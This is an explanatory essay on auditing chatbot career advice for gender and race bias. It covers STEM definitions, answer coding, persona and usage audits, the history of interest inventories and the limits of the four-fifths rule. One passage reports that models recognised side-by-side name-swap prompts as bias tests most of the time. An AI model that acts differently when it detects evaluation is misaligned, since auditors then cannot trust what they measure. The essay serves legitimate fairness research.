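The US government has no single definition of a STEM occupation. The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is the federal list of occupations, and the SOC Policy Committee's *Options for defining STEM (Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics) occupations* (2019) gives agencies options to choose from. One of its domains contains life and physical science, engineering, mathematics and information technology, with social science as a separate subdomain. A second, "science- and engineering-related" domain contains architecture and health.

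The Bureau of Labor Statistics' regular STEM data set includes architecture but leaves out health and social science. By that definition, there were about 10.2 million STEM jobs in May 2023 (Watson, 2025, *Employment and wages for alternate definitions of science, technology, engineering, and mathematics*). Adding health and social science raises the total to 20.7 million. Most of the added jobs are in health, which includes 3.2 million registered nurses, compared with 1.7 million software developers in the narrower count.

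The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), another federal agency, goes wider still. Its definition adds "middle-skill" jobs that need technical knowledge but no bachelor's degree. Electricians and technicians were among the workers its analyses used to omit, according to COSSA (2023), an association of social science organizations. The counts for 2023 in NCSES's *U.S. STEM Workforce* make it possible to work out the share of working women and men in STEM under each version:

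| Occupations included | Women | Men | Women's share ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering (S&E) | 3.9% | 9.5% | 0.41 |
| S&E plus S&E-related, mostly health | 16.7% | 15.6% | 1.07 |
| Those two plus middle-skill | 18.8% | 31.2% | 0.60 |

The rows describe the same workers in the same year. Women are well behind men in the first and third rows and slightly ahead in the second.

Counting nursing as STEM has a large effect on the ratio because 87.9% of registered nurses are women, according to *What's in a Name*, from the Institute for Women's Policy Research. Language models reproduce the association. In *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), a model without chat training completed a sentence about what a new graduate "wants to become", and "nurse" was among the most likely completions after female names. In the invented audit, suppose that the original count excluded nursing, and that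 nursing was the first recommendation for 92 of the women and 24 of the men. Counting it as STEM would raise the women's rate from 34% to 42% and the men's from 42% to 44%, which would raise the ratio from 0.81 to 0.95.

The definition of STEM can also change which group falls below the four-fifths line. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the occupations that an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, most often assigned to people of different groups. For White people, 48% of the answers were software engineer and the rest were outside STEM and health. For Asian people, 42% were software engineer and 58% were dentists and doctors. If health jobs don't count as STEM, the Asian rate is 0.88 of the White rate. If they do, the Asian rate is 100% and the White rate is 0.48 of it. For Hispanic people, the model gave only teachers and nurses, so their STEM rate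 is zero without health jobs and 26% with them. The model was assigning jobs rather than recommending them, but a recommendation audit would have the same problem.

IWPR argues that nursing requires advanced scientific training and that labeling it merely "STEM-related" undervalues work done mostly by women. The American Nurses Association is campaigning for nursing to be classified as STEM, and the next revision of the federal classification is due in 2028. IWPR's argument is reasonable where status and access to STEM funding are concerned. But auditors usually want to know whether a model steers women away from engineering and computing, and a definition that includes nursing can hide this. The auditor should use a narrow definition for the main ratio and report health occupations separately.

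An auditor who reports health separately but treats it as one field can still miss differences within it. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study of OpenAI's own models, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) give the example of a chatbot that advises Mary to be a nurse and John to be a doctor. Whether or not the definition of STEM includes health, both answers are classified the same way, so the ratio doesn't reflect the difference between them.

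Social science is a small part of employment, at about 420,000 jobs in Watson's figures, but it could be a larger part of an audit because the model may recommend psychology or economics more often than their share of jobs would suggest. If women receive more of those recommendations than men, counting them as STEM will narrow the gap, much as counting nursing does.

### Coding the text

Once the auditor has a definition, a person or a program has to apply it to thousands of answers. The SOC Policy Committee's *Detailed 2018 SOC occupations included in STEM* (2019) can serve as a coding table, since it marks each listed occupation with its subdomain. The auditor also needs written rules for answers the table doesn't settle, such as "something in data" or "health technology". Schoolteachers need a rule too, because the committee's scheme covers college teachers of science but not schoolteachers.

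The usual check is to have two people code the same sample separately and compare the results. Raw agreement flatters them, because two coders who guessed would still agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders each mark 38% of answers as STEM, they would agree on about 53% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.79. After comparing a language model's labels with the human ones, the auditor can have the model code the remaining answers.

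Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, collected university programs that three small models recommended to invented students. Because the programs had inconsistent names, they gave a larger model a few labeled examples and had it assign each program to one or more of five subject areas. They then reviewed the output by hand to limit the classifier's own biases. One area was "Life Sciences & Medicine", so a STEM count built on those labels could not separate biology from medicine.

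A model that codes recommendations as STEM or non-STEM may be more accurate for some groups than for others. Eloundou and colleagues had a model judge whether pairs of chatbot answers reflected harmful stereotypes, then compared its ratings with human ratings. The correlation was 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic-sounding and White-sounding names. When the instructions revealed which answer had gone to which group, the model labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. Deciding whether "civil engineer" is a STEM job is much easier than judging a stereotype, but coders should still work without seeing names or pronouns.

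Coding errors can create a gap or hide one. Suppose a model recommends STEM to 40% of men and 40% of women. If the coder misses 5% of the men's STEM answers and 25% of the women's, perhaps because the women's have less familiar job titles, the measured rates are 38% and 30%. The ratio is 0.79, so the auditor flags a gap that does not exist. Errors at the same rate in both groups can also mislead. If the true rates are 40% and 30%, the ratio is 0.75, but a coder who wrongly marks 10% of each group's non-STEM answers as STEM would measure 46% and 37%. That ratio is 0.80, just above the four-fifths threshold. The auditor should therefore check coding accuracy within each group, even if the overall kappa is good.

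### The persona audit

In a persona audit, the auditor writes a set of requests for career advice, each with facts about interests, grades or experience. The auditor then makes one copy of each request for each group and adds a cue to membership in that group. They send each copy to the model several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers, and start a fresh session each time. Finally, the auditor codes the answers without seeing the cue and compares the rates of STEM recommendations across groups.

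Shailya and colleagues built 360 profiles from every combination of three genders, three economic classes and 40 nationalities. In their basic prompt, a final-year student stated those three facts and asked for three universities with suitable master's programs. The prompt gave no field of study, so the model had little information besides demographics. Another version added the student's undergraduate subject and a strong academic record. An auditor of career advice should use both kinds of prompt. The basic kind shows what the model recommends to each group by default, but any gap between groups may shrink or disappear when users describe their interests.

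Every group must receive the same set of requests. Vohra and Ravikiran designed their study to ensure this, but in a subsample used for one side experiment, the groups accidentally received different job applications. Applicants with Black names appeared to be rated 0.32 points lower. The difference shrank to 0.01 when the comparison used the same applications.

Prompts written by the auditor may not resemble what people really ask. Eloundou and colleagues avoided this by taking the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generating several answers to each, changing only the user's name. They could not replay whole conversations, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. Outside auditors rarely have access to the company chat logs that this method requires.

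Some audits that look similar start with an occupation instead of a person. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave four models the names of 41 occupations and had them invent more than 1.5 million workers. This gives the share of invented engineers who are women. An impact ratio requires the share of women to whom a model recommends engineering, which cannot be calculated from the first share.

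### Why a persona gap needs a stricter standard

If only the cue differs, a gap too large to be due to chance shows that the model responds to the cue. This resembles disparate treatment more than disparate impact, because disparate impact involves a neutral practice, and a model that changes its answer when a user is called Emily is not applying one.

A 20% tolerance has no evident justification here. The agencies' practical reasons for adopting one in 1978 do not apply to a persona audit, where the personas, unlike real applicants, differ only in the cue. Suppose a model recommends STEM to 50% of male personas and 45% of female personas who sent identical requests. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.80 threshold, yet one in ten women who would have received a STEM recommendation as men did not receive one. An employer that rejected one in ten qualified women because they were women could not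 use its hiring of the rest as a defense.

A persona audit should therefore compare the ratio with 1, with an allowance for chance that shrinks as the auditor runs more prompts. The auditor still has to decide how large an effect is worth fixing, but nobody derived 0.8 for that purpose.

Some responses to a cue may be helpful, such as telling a woman about a scholarship for women in engineering. Eloundou and colleagues accept that there is a case for tailoring answers to a user's group in some contexts, but note that names do not reliably reveal a person's group. Examples like the scholarship are a good reason to read the answers before calling a difference harmful, but it is hard to see how they could justify recommending engineering itself less often to women than to men who asked the same question.

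### Names and other cues

These comparisons assume that the cue signals only group membership, which is rarely true of names. *AgentFairBench* (2026) had several models describe the people they associated with a set of names. The models agreed closely on gender, with a kappa of 0.93. But one model associated 93% of the Black-coded names with lower social status, another associated none of them with it, and no model did so for any White-coded name. A gap between Black-coded and White-coded names may therefore partly reflect perceived class. Names are a better cue for gender than for race, though they still carry associations with age and class.

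Finding suitable names can also be hard. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) looked for 40 first names for each combination of gender and race, each at least 90% likely to belong to the intended racial group. Too few names qualified for Hispanic men and for Asian men and women, so it lowered the threshold for Asian names to 80%. Names that signal race less clearly can produce a smaller gap in recommendations even if the model treats the groups just as differently.

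The auditor can test a cue by asking the model which gender or race the cue suggests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) did this for every name it used, and all the models' answers matched the intended gender or race. This test confirms that the model recognizes the cue, but it cannot separate the effect of race from that of status or region.

The audit's result may depend on which cue signals the user's demographic group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels across 14.8 million prompts. Cues for the same group changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, and the measured bias varied in size and direction, according to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). *One Persona, Many Cues, Different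 Results* (2026) found that explicit statements produced larger differences than names or chat history, but noted that such statements may be less natural. Gendered pronouns are not a natural cue either, because people asking for career advice refer to themselves as "I".

This is a particular problem for nonbinary personas, because no set of names clearly signals that a person is nonbinary. If an auditor uses names for men and women but an explicit statement for nonbinary users, any difference in recommendations could come from the strength of the cue rather than the user's gender. It is better to state gender explicitly for every persona and to test names separately for men and women.

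Models can also recognize an obvious test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names side by side, and every model ranked the candidates as equal. When asked afterward what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test about 89% of the time. When the applications varied in quality, they volunteered that answer only 2% of the time. The models also ranked the candidates as equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. Still, a career audit should present one persona at a time, among varied requests.

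### The usage audit

In a usage audit, the auditor samples real conversations, selects those in which users asked for career advice, identifies each user's group, and codes the answers. This shows the advice men and women actually received, which a persona audit cannot do. But the auditor holds nothing fixed, so the gap reflects both the model's behavior and differences in what users asked for.

The assistant in the invented audit could produce the same numbers without responding to gender at all. Suppose it recommends STEM first to 70% of users who say they like mathematics and to 20% of everyone else, regardless of gender. If 44% of the men and 28% of the women mention liking mathematics, the STEM recommendation rates are 42% and 34%, as in the audit. A persona audit of the same assistant would give a ratio of 1. Whether the women's lower rate would still be a problem depends on what one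 thinks the rates ought to be.

Gaebler and colleagues used both designs on the same applications. The impact ratios for the real applicants could reflect either bias in the model or differences in the groups' qualifications, so the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, changing names, pronouns and other details. Across eight models, female candidates received moderately higher ratings than otherwise identical male candidates, and the models generally rated minority candidates above White ones.

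Passing a persona audit gives limited assurance because a model that never sees a name may still respond to other signs of group membership. Removing names, pronouns and similar details from the real applications changed the impact ratios little, and models could still infer applicants' race and gender accurately. The same could happen in career advice through a user's writing style or choice of topic. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that name swaps do not detect these effects. Models may also receive names less often than a persona audit implies. When Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

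The hardest part of a usage audit may be finding out users' race and gender. Gaebler and colleagues had no self-reported data on either, so they coded both by watching the applicants' interview videos. A chatbot company usually has no video. It can ask users, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Guessing gender from first names misses nonbinary users and misclassifies some of the rest. If a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women in the invented audit were in the wrong group, true rates of 42% and 34% would appear as about 41% and 35%, and the ratio would rise from 0.81 to 0.84.

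Guessing a user's gender from the conversation itself is worse. A classifier that treats an interest in programming as a sign that the user is a man will put women who asked about programming in the men's group. Their STEM recommendations will then raise the men's rate, and the ratio will fall because of the classifier.

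## Whether equal STEM rates are the right expectation

An impact ratio of 0.81 looks low only if we expect a ratio near 1. That expectation is easy to defend in hiring, because everyone who applied wanted the job. But men and women who ask for career advice may want different things, and if they do, a model whose recommendations reflect their preferences will recommend STEM at different rates. Psychologists argued over the same problem in the 1970s, when people got career suggestions from a paper questionnaire.

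### The dispute over interest inventories

A vocational interest inventory is a questionnaire about how much people would like various activities. Their answers are converted into scores for different kinds of work, and a counselor suggests careers in the fields with the highest scores. Some inventories had separate forms for men and women. The publisher of the Strong, a widely used inventory, merged its two forms in 1974, but men and women still answered the questions differently. For example, most men and few women said they would like to repair a car, and the reverse was true of looking after small children. Hanson, Prediger and Schussel (1977), in *Development and Validation of Sex-Balanced Interest Inventory Scales*, report gaps of more than 15 percentage points between men and women on about half the items in traditional inventories.

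In 1974, the National Institute of Education, a federal research agency, published guidelines on sex bias in interest inventories. *Men and Things, Women and People* (Su, Rounds and Armstrong, 2009) says the guidelines' most controversial proposal was that men and women should get similar scores, as far as validity allowed. Researchers at the American College Testing Program (ACT) supported the idea, and the psychologist John Holland and his colleagues opposed it, with each side defending its own inventory.

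Dale Prediger and Gary Hanson of ACT called an inventory sex-restrictive if it suggested careers to men and women in different proportions. This definition is close to the idea behind the impact ratio but sets no threshold. They distinguished restrictiveness from bias, and for ACT's researchers the main question was whether evidence of validity could justify the difference. Similarly, in employment law, a gap in selection rates leads to a demand that the employer validate its test.

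Holland saw no need to apologize for the difference because he thought inventories "simply tally the effects of one's life history and heredity". He and two colleagues argued in 1974 that the distribution of interest scores should match the distribution of jobs. Among workers with at least some college education, 70% of women and 20% of men were in "social" occupations such as teaching, while 5% of women and 21% of men were in scientific ones. They wrote that evening out an inventory's suggestions between men and women would mislead many women into thinking their interests suited jobs they usually did not get.

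Prediger and Cole (1975), in *Sex-Role Socialization and Employment Realities*, replied that by this standard an inventory from the 1850s would have suggested farming to nearly all men and homemaking to nearly all women. They traced the disagreement to two hypotheses about job satisfaction. Under the "socialization dominance" hypothesis, people are satisfied only in work that fits their upbringing, so unequal suggestions are accurate. Under "opportunity dominance", people find satisfaction in a wider range of work once it opens to them, so unequal suggestions hold them back. Neither side had much evidence about how satisfied women would be in fields that had only begun to admit them.

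Checking which inventory better predicts people's careers doesn't settle the matter. In one study of women at two kinds of college, guessing the most common type of occupation for every woman matched their stated preferences 72% and 62% of the time, more often than Holland's inventory did. Prediger and Cole concluded that a counselor should ask which careers a person ought to consider, not which one she will probably enter. The same applies to a language model, because it could predict careers quite well by repeating stereotypes.

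### Same-sex norms and sex-balanced items

ACT's first remedy was same-sex norms, which compare a woman's answers only with other women's. A woman who reports more mechanical interest than 90% of women gets a high mechanical score, even if the average man reports as much. Prediger and Cole compared this to measuring interest in snow in Minnesota and Mississippi, where the same answer would mean different things. With same-sex norms, similar proportions of men and women get their highest score in each field.

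The two camps disagreed about whether same-sex norms made the results more or less valid, partly because they counted differently. ACT followed community college students for about five years and checked whether their highest interest score matched their later job or job plans. Averaged across fields, same-sex norms were right for 44% of women and raw scores for 36%. This average gave 37 women in business and leadership fields as much weight as 260 in social ones. In a 1978 paper reprinted in Holland's *My Life with a Theory* (2020), Gottfredson and Holland counted every woman equally and found that raw scores were right for 61% and same-sex norms for 48%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because raw scores did better for the many women who went into traditional fields, while same-sex norms did better across the less common ones.

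A more basic drawback of same-sex norms is that a man and a woman who give identical answers get different scores. Hanson and colleagues acknowledged that some people considered this unfair and that the reasoning behind the norms was often hard to explain to counselors.

They therefore tried changing the questions. They tested more than 200 items on over 10,000 people, looking for activities that men and women liked at rates within ten percentage points of each other. Most of the 90 items in the resulting inventory met that standard. On its technical scale, male and female scores overlapped by 82%, compared with 35% on Holland's inventory. The same answers gave everyone the same score, without separate norms for men and women.

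Balancing the items by sex seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. Lamb and Prediger, in *Criterion-Related Validity of Sex-Restrictive and Unisex Interest Scales*, found that balanced and traditional scales had comparable validity, although they worked at ACT. Johnson (1978), in *A "unisex" occupational scale for the Strong-Campbell Interest Inventory*, cut one of the Strong's scales from 39 items to the 20 that were balanced. The shorter scale was nearly as reliable and valid over short periods. Gottfredson and Holland had less success with an inventory made up entirely of job titles. They found few balanced replacements that worked, and changing "salesman" to "salesperson" did not change women's scores.

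Even ACT's balanced inventory would fail the four-fifths rule for some types of work. Its results pointed users to regions on a map of careers. Among the 11th graders who tried it, 25% of boys and 8% of girls landed in the two regions for work with machines and materials, a ratio of 0.34. ACT also estimated the results for a national sample by converting scores from an older inventory. The estimates were 17% of boys and 13% of girls, a ratio of 0.77.

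### How far stated interests differ

Su and colleagues combined data from 47 interest inventories and about 503,000 people. On average, men were more interested than women in engineering (*d* = 1.11), science (*d* = 0.36) and mathematics (*d* = 0.34), where *d* is the difference between the male and female averages in standard deviations.

To see what these gaps would mean for an audit, suppose that an assistant recommends a field to everyone whose interest in it is above the median man's. Half the men get the recommendation. If the scores of men and women follow bell curves of equal width, the women's share depends only on *d*:

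| Interest | *d* | Women above the men's median | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, all inventories | 1.11 | 13% | 0.27 |
| Engineering, most balanced items | 0.58 | 28% | 0.56 |
| Science, all inventories | 0.36 | 36% | 0.72 |
| Science, most balanced items | −0.05 | 52% | 1.04 |

This assistant ignores gender, yet the four-fifths rule would flag it for engineering no matter how the inventory's questions were worded. For science, the result depends on the wording. Su and colleagues classified inventories as balanced partly by how much men's and women's scores overlapped, so balanced inventories show a smaller gap partly because of how they were classified. Still, an inventory can measure interest in science without producing a large gap between men and women.

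The 0.81 for women in the invented audit could therefore come from an assistant that is biased against women or one that favors them. If the audit's users resembled the people in these studies, an assistant that followed their stated interests might well produce a lower ratio, so one that produced 0.81 could even be favoring women. But people who ask a chatbot for career advice are not a random sample, so the auditor would have to find out what they said they wanted.

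Later data show much the same pattern. In *Vocational Interests in the United States* (2016), Morris, who worked for the Strong's publisher, found a gap between men and women of 1.14 in "realistic" interests, which include mechanical and outdoor work, and 0.32 in "investigative" ones, which include science. The overall difference had narrowed slightly among people aged 18 to 22. Across all interests combined, the profiles of men and women overlapped by only 27%. That figure suggests a larger difference than the gap for science alone, but Eagly and Revelle show that the same data can yield small or large sex differences depending on how many indicators a researcher combines.

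Differences in interests by race and ethnicity were generally very small in Morris's data. An auditor who finds a low ratio for Black or Hispanic users therefore has less reason to suspect that interests explain it, though unequal schooling still might. These studies compared men with women, so they provide no baseline for the nonbinary users in the invented audit.

Averages are also a poor guide to individuals' interests. In science and mathematics, the range covering the middle half of each sex was about five times as wide as the gap between the averages. A model that inferred a user's interest in science from her gender would often be wrong, and it could ask her instead.

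### Whether advice and stereotypes shape interests

If stereotypes cause the difference in interests, a model that bases its recommendations on those interests passes the stereotypes on. The research that Su and colleagues review links boys' and girls' interests to role models, parents' expectations and experience at school. Some psychologists go further and argue that small cues around people affect their interests, and that more women would be interested in mathematics and science if they expected to belong and succeed in those fields.

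Trends over time are harder to interpret. Su and colleagues found that sex differences on interest inventories have shrunk little since the 1930s, although the engineering gap was somewhat smaller in younger generations. Yet women went from a minority in every scientific discipline in the 1960s to a majority of master's graduates in biology, psychology and the social sciences. Since measured interests changed so little, something other than interest must have kept many women out of those fields. A counselor in 1960 who relied on employment patterns would have given many of them bad advice. Women remain a minority in engineering and the physical sciences, and interests may explain more of the gap there.

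There is less evidence that a single piece of advice changes anyone's interests. By 1979 researchers had run about 50 studies of how inventories affect the people who take them, many with random assignment. In a talk that year, Holland reported that the careers people aspired to were distributed very similarly before and after taking an inventory. Inventories that gave men and women similar suggestions affected them no differently from inventories that gave divergent ones. Holland was defending his own inventory, and the studies followed people for three months at most. They are also weak evidence about a chatbot that someone consults repeatedly from the age of 14. But they suggest that one unequal recommendation probably does less harm than years of unequal encouragement.

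### Three expectations

An auditor could expect a fair model to recommend STEM to every group at the same overall rate, or only at the same rate among people with the same interests and preparation. The auditor could instead require only that the model give identical advice when the cue to the user's group is all that changes. The hypothetical assistant below meets the last two standards but not the first.

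| Stated interest in STEM | Recommendation rate | Men | Men recommended STEM | Women | Women recommended STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 400 | 280 | 200 | 140 |
| Medium | 30% | 300 | 90 | 300 | 90 |
| Low | 10% | 300 | 30 | 500 | 50 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 1,000 | 280 (28%) |

The ratio is 0.70, so the four-fifths rule flags the women's rate. At every level of interest the ratio is 1.

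The best argument for expecting models to recommend STEM to men and women at equal rates overall is that stated interests already reflect the effects of discouragement, and an adviser to millions of people should not add to them. This standard also removes an easy excuse, because a company that may adjust for any difference between men and women can probably find one that explains the gap away.

To equalize the rates, the assistant in the example would have to recommend STEM to another 120 women. Raising the women's rates in proportion would mean recommending it to 100% of highly interested women, against 70% of equally interested men. Same-sex norms work in roughly this way, and for a chatbot it would mean giving different answers to the same question because of the user's gender. The company could instead narrow the gap by making the assistant give less weight to everyone's interests. If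 it recommended STEM to 50%, 40% and 30% of users at the three levels of interest, 41% of men and 37% of women would get a STEM recommendation. This would raise the ratio to 0.90 by making the advice worse.

Sex-balanced questions, like those in some interest inventories, may be a better approach. An assistant that asks about designing things or solving problems, as well as about cars and computers, may discover interests that a woman had not thought to describe as technical. That could raise the ratio without treating anyone differently, though balancing the items in the inventories worked much better for science than for engineering.

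One standard is that women and men with the same level of interest and preparation should get STEM recommendations at equal rates. Under this standard, people who want different things should get different advice. An auditor can summarize the comparison by applying the women's rate at each level to the men's mix of interests. Suppose the assistant recommended STEM to only 60%, 25% and 8% of women at the three levels. The overall rate for women would be 23.5%, or 0.59 times the men's rate. With the men's mix of interests, it would be 33.9%, or 0.85 times the men's rate. Differences in interest would account for part of the shortfall, and the assistant's treatment of equally interested women would account for the rest.

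It is hard to decide who is equally interested. Prediger and Hanson compared more than 39,000 men and women in the same 104 occupations. Hanson and colleagues report that their raw interest scores differed substantially and along stereotyped lines, so a woman with a medium score might suit engineering as well as a man with a high one. Schaubhut, in a later study for the Strong's publisher, found that women and men in the same occupation generally have similar interests, but less so in the "realistic" occupations, where similarity matters most for a STEM audit. Measurement is also a problem. *What Do Interest Inventories Measure?* (Phan, Chu and colleagues, 2022) compared four major inventories, including ACT's and Holland's. The scores were highly correlated, but the inventories often gave the same respondents different results.

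Adjusting for preparation is just as difficult. The research organization HumRRO recommends considering aptitudes alongside interests because together they give a more complete picture of the careers a person might explore. That makes sense for advice, and an auditor should compare users with similar grades and courses. But if a school steered girls away from physics, adjusting for physics courses removes the effect of that steering from the audit. The auditor should report the ratio before and after each adjustment to show its effect.

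Under one standard, a model should give identical advice when only the gender cue changes. A persona audit tests this directly. Because both personas state the same interests, the standard does not depend on why men's and women's interests differ. Raw scores on Holland's inventory met this standard, but same-sex norms did not, because they could give a man and a woman different scores for the same answers.

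Prediger and Cole's snow analogy is the most serious argument against giving girls and boys identical advice. If girls hear little encouragement to like machines, a girl who mentions liking them may be more committed than a boy who uses the same words, and identical advice would underrate her. The argument has some force for an inventory that can compare her with thousands of other girls. It has much less for a chatbot that has only a first name to go on, and it could justify lower expectations of boys as easily as higher ones of girls. Identical advice is the safest minimum, but it is not enough by itself. An assistant that recommended teaching to everyone who mentioned liking children, even those who also liked physics, would pass a persona audit while steering many women away from science.

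An unequal overall STEM rate in a usage audit is a reason to look at what people asked for, much as Title IX's counseling rule requires a school to look for the cause of a disproportion.

### Whether a STEM recommendation is a benefit

The four-fifths rule counts selections, which every applicant wants, but a person may not want a STEM recommendation. An assistant can name only one career first, so the 120 additional women in the example would each lose a first recommendation in another field. That could make the answer less useful to a woman who hopes to become a nurse or a lawyer.

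People asking for career advice may not want new ideas. Holland described an experiment in which high school students said what they expected from an interest inventory. Most of all, they wanted reassurance about a career they already had in mind. Boys tended to want fewer options, and girls were about evenly divided between wanting more and wanting fewer. A user who wants reassurance benefits from a STEM recommendation mainly if she was already hoping to hear it, although an honest adviser would sometimes have to disappoint her.

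There is still a good case for treating a STEM recommendation as a benefit to many users. STEM jobs pay more than average, and a student who has never considered engineering cannot choose it. Prediger and Cole argued that omitting a suitable career does more harm than suggesting an unsuitable one, because a person can easily reject a suggestion but may never learn about a career that nobody mentioned. This argument is persuasive for a list of ten careers, but weaker for an audit that counts only the first recommendation, where adding one career displaces another.

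The benefit is clearest for users who say they like science or mathematics and for those who are undecided. An auditor could therefore calculate the ratio separately for these users and give less weight to those who have already chosen another field. In the example, 70% of highly interested men and 70% of highly interested women get a STEM recommendation, so women who want one are not at a disadvantage. An auditor should also check whether the assistant recommends engineering to men with little interest in STEM because they are men. This is bad advice, but the impact ratio counts it as an advantage for them.

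## How the 0.8 threshold behaves at different recommendation rates

The 0.8 threshold can give odd results even when an auditor knows each group's true STEM recommendation rate, so that chance plays no part. The gap it allows between two groups grows with their rates. Whether the threshold is met can also change if the auditor counts non-STEM answers instead of STEM ones, or if the model lists more careers.

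### Ratio, difference and odds ratio

The impact ratio is one of three common ways to compare two rates. The difference, in percentage points, is simply one rate minus the other. The odds ratio uses odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A rate of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and a rate of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. If *r* is the reference group's rate and *p* is the other group's:

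ratio = *p* ÷ *r*

difference = *r* − *p*

odds ratio = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)]

Equal rates give a ratio of 1, a difference of 0 and an odds ratio of 1.

| Outcome counted | Reference group | Other group | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, very selective employer | 2% | 1.5% | 0.75 | 0.5 points | 0.75 |
| Hired, unselective employer | 90% | 73% | 0.81 | 17 points | 0.30 |
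| STEM first, invented audit | 42% (men) | 34% (women) | 0.81 | 8 points | 0.71 |
| Non-STEM first, invented audit | 66% (women) | 58% (men) | 0.88 | 8 points | 0.71 |
| STEM first, technical college | 90% (men) | 75% (women) | 0.83 | 15 points | 0.33 |
| Non-STEM first, technical college | 25% (women) | 10% (men) | 0.40 | 15 points | 0.33 |

The example of the two employers comes from Raghavan and Kim, who compare white and Black applicants. Only the selective employer falls below the threshold. Yet for every 1,000 Black applicants, the gap in hiring rates would mean 5 fewer hires at the selective employer and 170 fewer at the other. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the selective employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity.

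A ratio of 0.8 allows a gap of one-fifth of the reference group's rate. That is 0.4 percentage points when the reference rate is 2%, 8.4 points when it is 42%, and 18 points when it is 90%. In 1978, the year the agencies adopted the rule, the legal scholar Elaine Shoben objected that it "neglects the magnitude of differences in pass rates" (quoted in Cascio and Aguinis).

The ratio still has some value at low rates, because a gap of a few percentage points can be a large relative disadvantage. If every selective employer in a profession hired Black applicants at 75% of the white rate, Black applicants would get a quarter fewer jobs across the profession than they would at the white rate, however small the gap at each firm. Similarly, if an assistant suggests aerospace engineering to 2% of men and 0.2% of women, the gap is only 1.8 points, but women are a tenth as likely as men to get the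 suggestion.

### Counting the opposite outcome

The technical college in the table is hypothetical. Its career assistant recommends STEM first to 90% of men and 75% of women, a ratio of 0.83, which passes the 0.8 threshold. If an auditor counted non-STEM recommendations instead, the rates would be 10% for men and 25% for women. Women would then be the reference group, and the ratio would be 0.40, which fails. The difference is 15 points and the odds ratio is 0.33 for either outcome.

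In general, the ratio is lower for the rarer outcome. If the two groups' STEM rates add up to less than 100%, the STEM ratio is lower, and if they add up to more, the non-STEM ratio is lower. In the invented audit they add up to 76%, so the STEM ratio of 0.81 is the lower of the two.

The agencies encountered this problem soon after adopting the rule. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives the example of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, supposing that this disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are then 90% and 96%, and their ratio is 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold. The agencies would still have found adverse impact, because the sample was large and Hispanic people were two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. They were comparing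 rates of the rarer outcome, rejection, although the rule uses selection rates.

The judges in the Boston hair-testing case also disagreed about whether to consider failure rates. The trial judge considered only pass rates. Black officers had passed at no less than 97% of the white rate, and he thought the question "not even close", according to Califano and Kappelman (2012). He said looking at failure rates "eludes the point" of a rule about selection.

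On appeal, the First Circuit answered with a hypothetical police department that fires 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white ones. Since 82% of the Black officers keep their jobs, the department passes the four-fifths rule. Comparing firing rates instead would flag this department, but it would also flag one that fired a single Black officer and nobody else, because the white firing rate would be zero. The court thought that result was clearly wrong too.

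Lawyers on each side of such a case can choose the description that suits them. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, Kayatta (2014) observed that Black officers could be described as one percentage point more likely to test positive, or as five times as likely. He found neither description helpful and turned to statistical significance, which was sensible for a court that had to decide whether chance explained the gap. Statistical significance doesn't help an auditor who already knows the gap is real and wants to know whether it is big enough to matter.

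An auditor of career advice should report two ratios between groups, one for how often people get a STEM recommendation and one for how often they don't. The ratio for the rarer outcome is more informative and should get more weight. When nearly everyone gets a recommendation, for example, that is the ratio for not getting one.

### Why longer lists raise the ratio

High rates are common under the any-item rule, which counts an answer as STEM if it includes at least one STEM career. The rate then depends heavily on how many careers the assistant lists.

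Suppose that each career on a list is STEM with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that a given item is not STEM is 1 − *p*, so the chance that none of *k* items is STEM is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one STEM item is whatever remains:

chance of at least one STEM item = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Let *p* be 0.30 for men and 0.20 for women. With three items per list, 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 of the men's lists contain no STEM career, so 65.7% contain at least one. For women, 1 − 0.512 = 0.488, so 48.8% of lists contain at least one.

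| Careers listed | Men with a STEM item | Women with a STEM item | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 10 points | 0.58 |
| 3 | 66% | 49% | 0.74 | 17 points | 0.50 |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 0.81 | 16 points | 0.41 |
| 10 | 97% | 89% | 0.92 | 8 points | 0.24 |

In every row, each career the assistant lists is in STEM 30% of the time for men and 20% of the time for women. The assistant fails the four-fifths rule when it lists four careers (a ratio of 0.78) but passes when it lists five. A developer could therefore make the assistant pass by making its lists longer.

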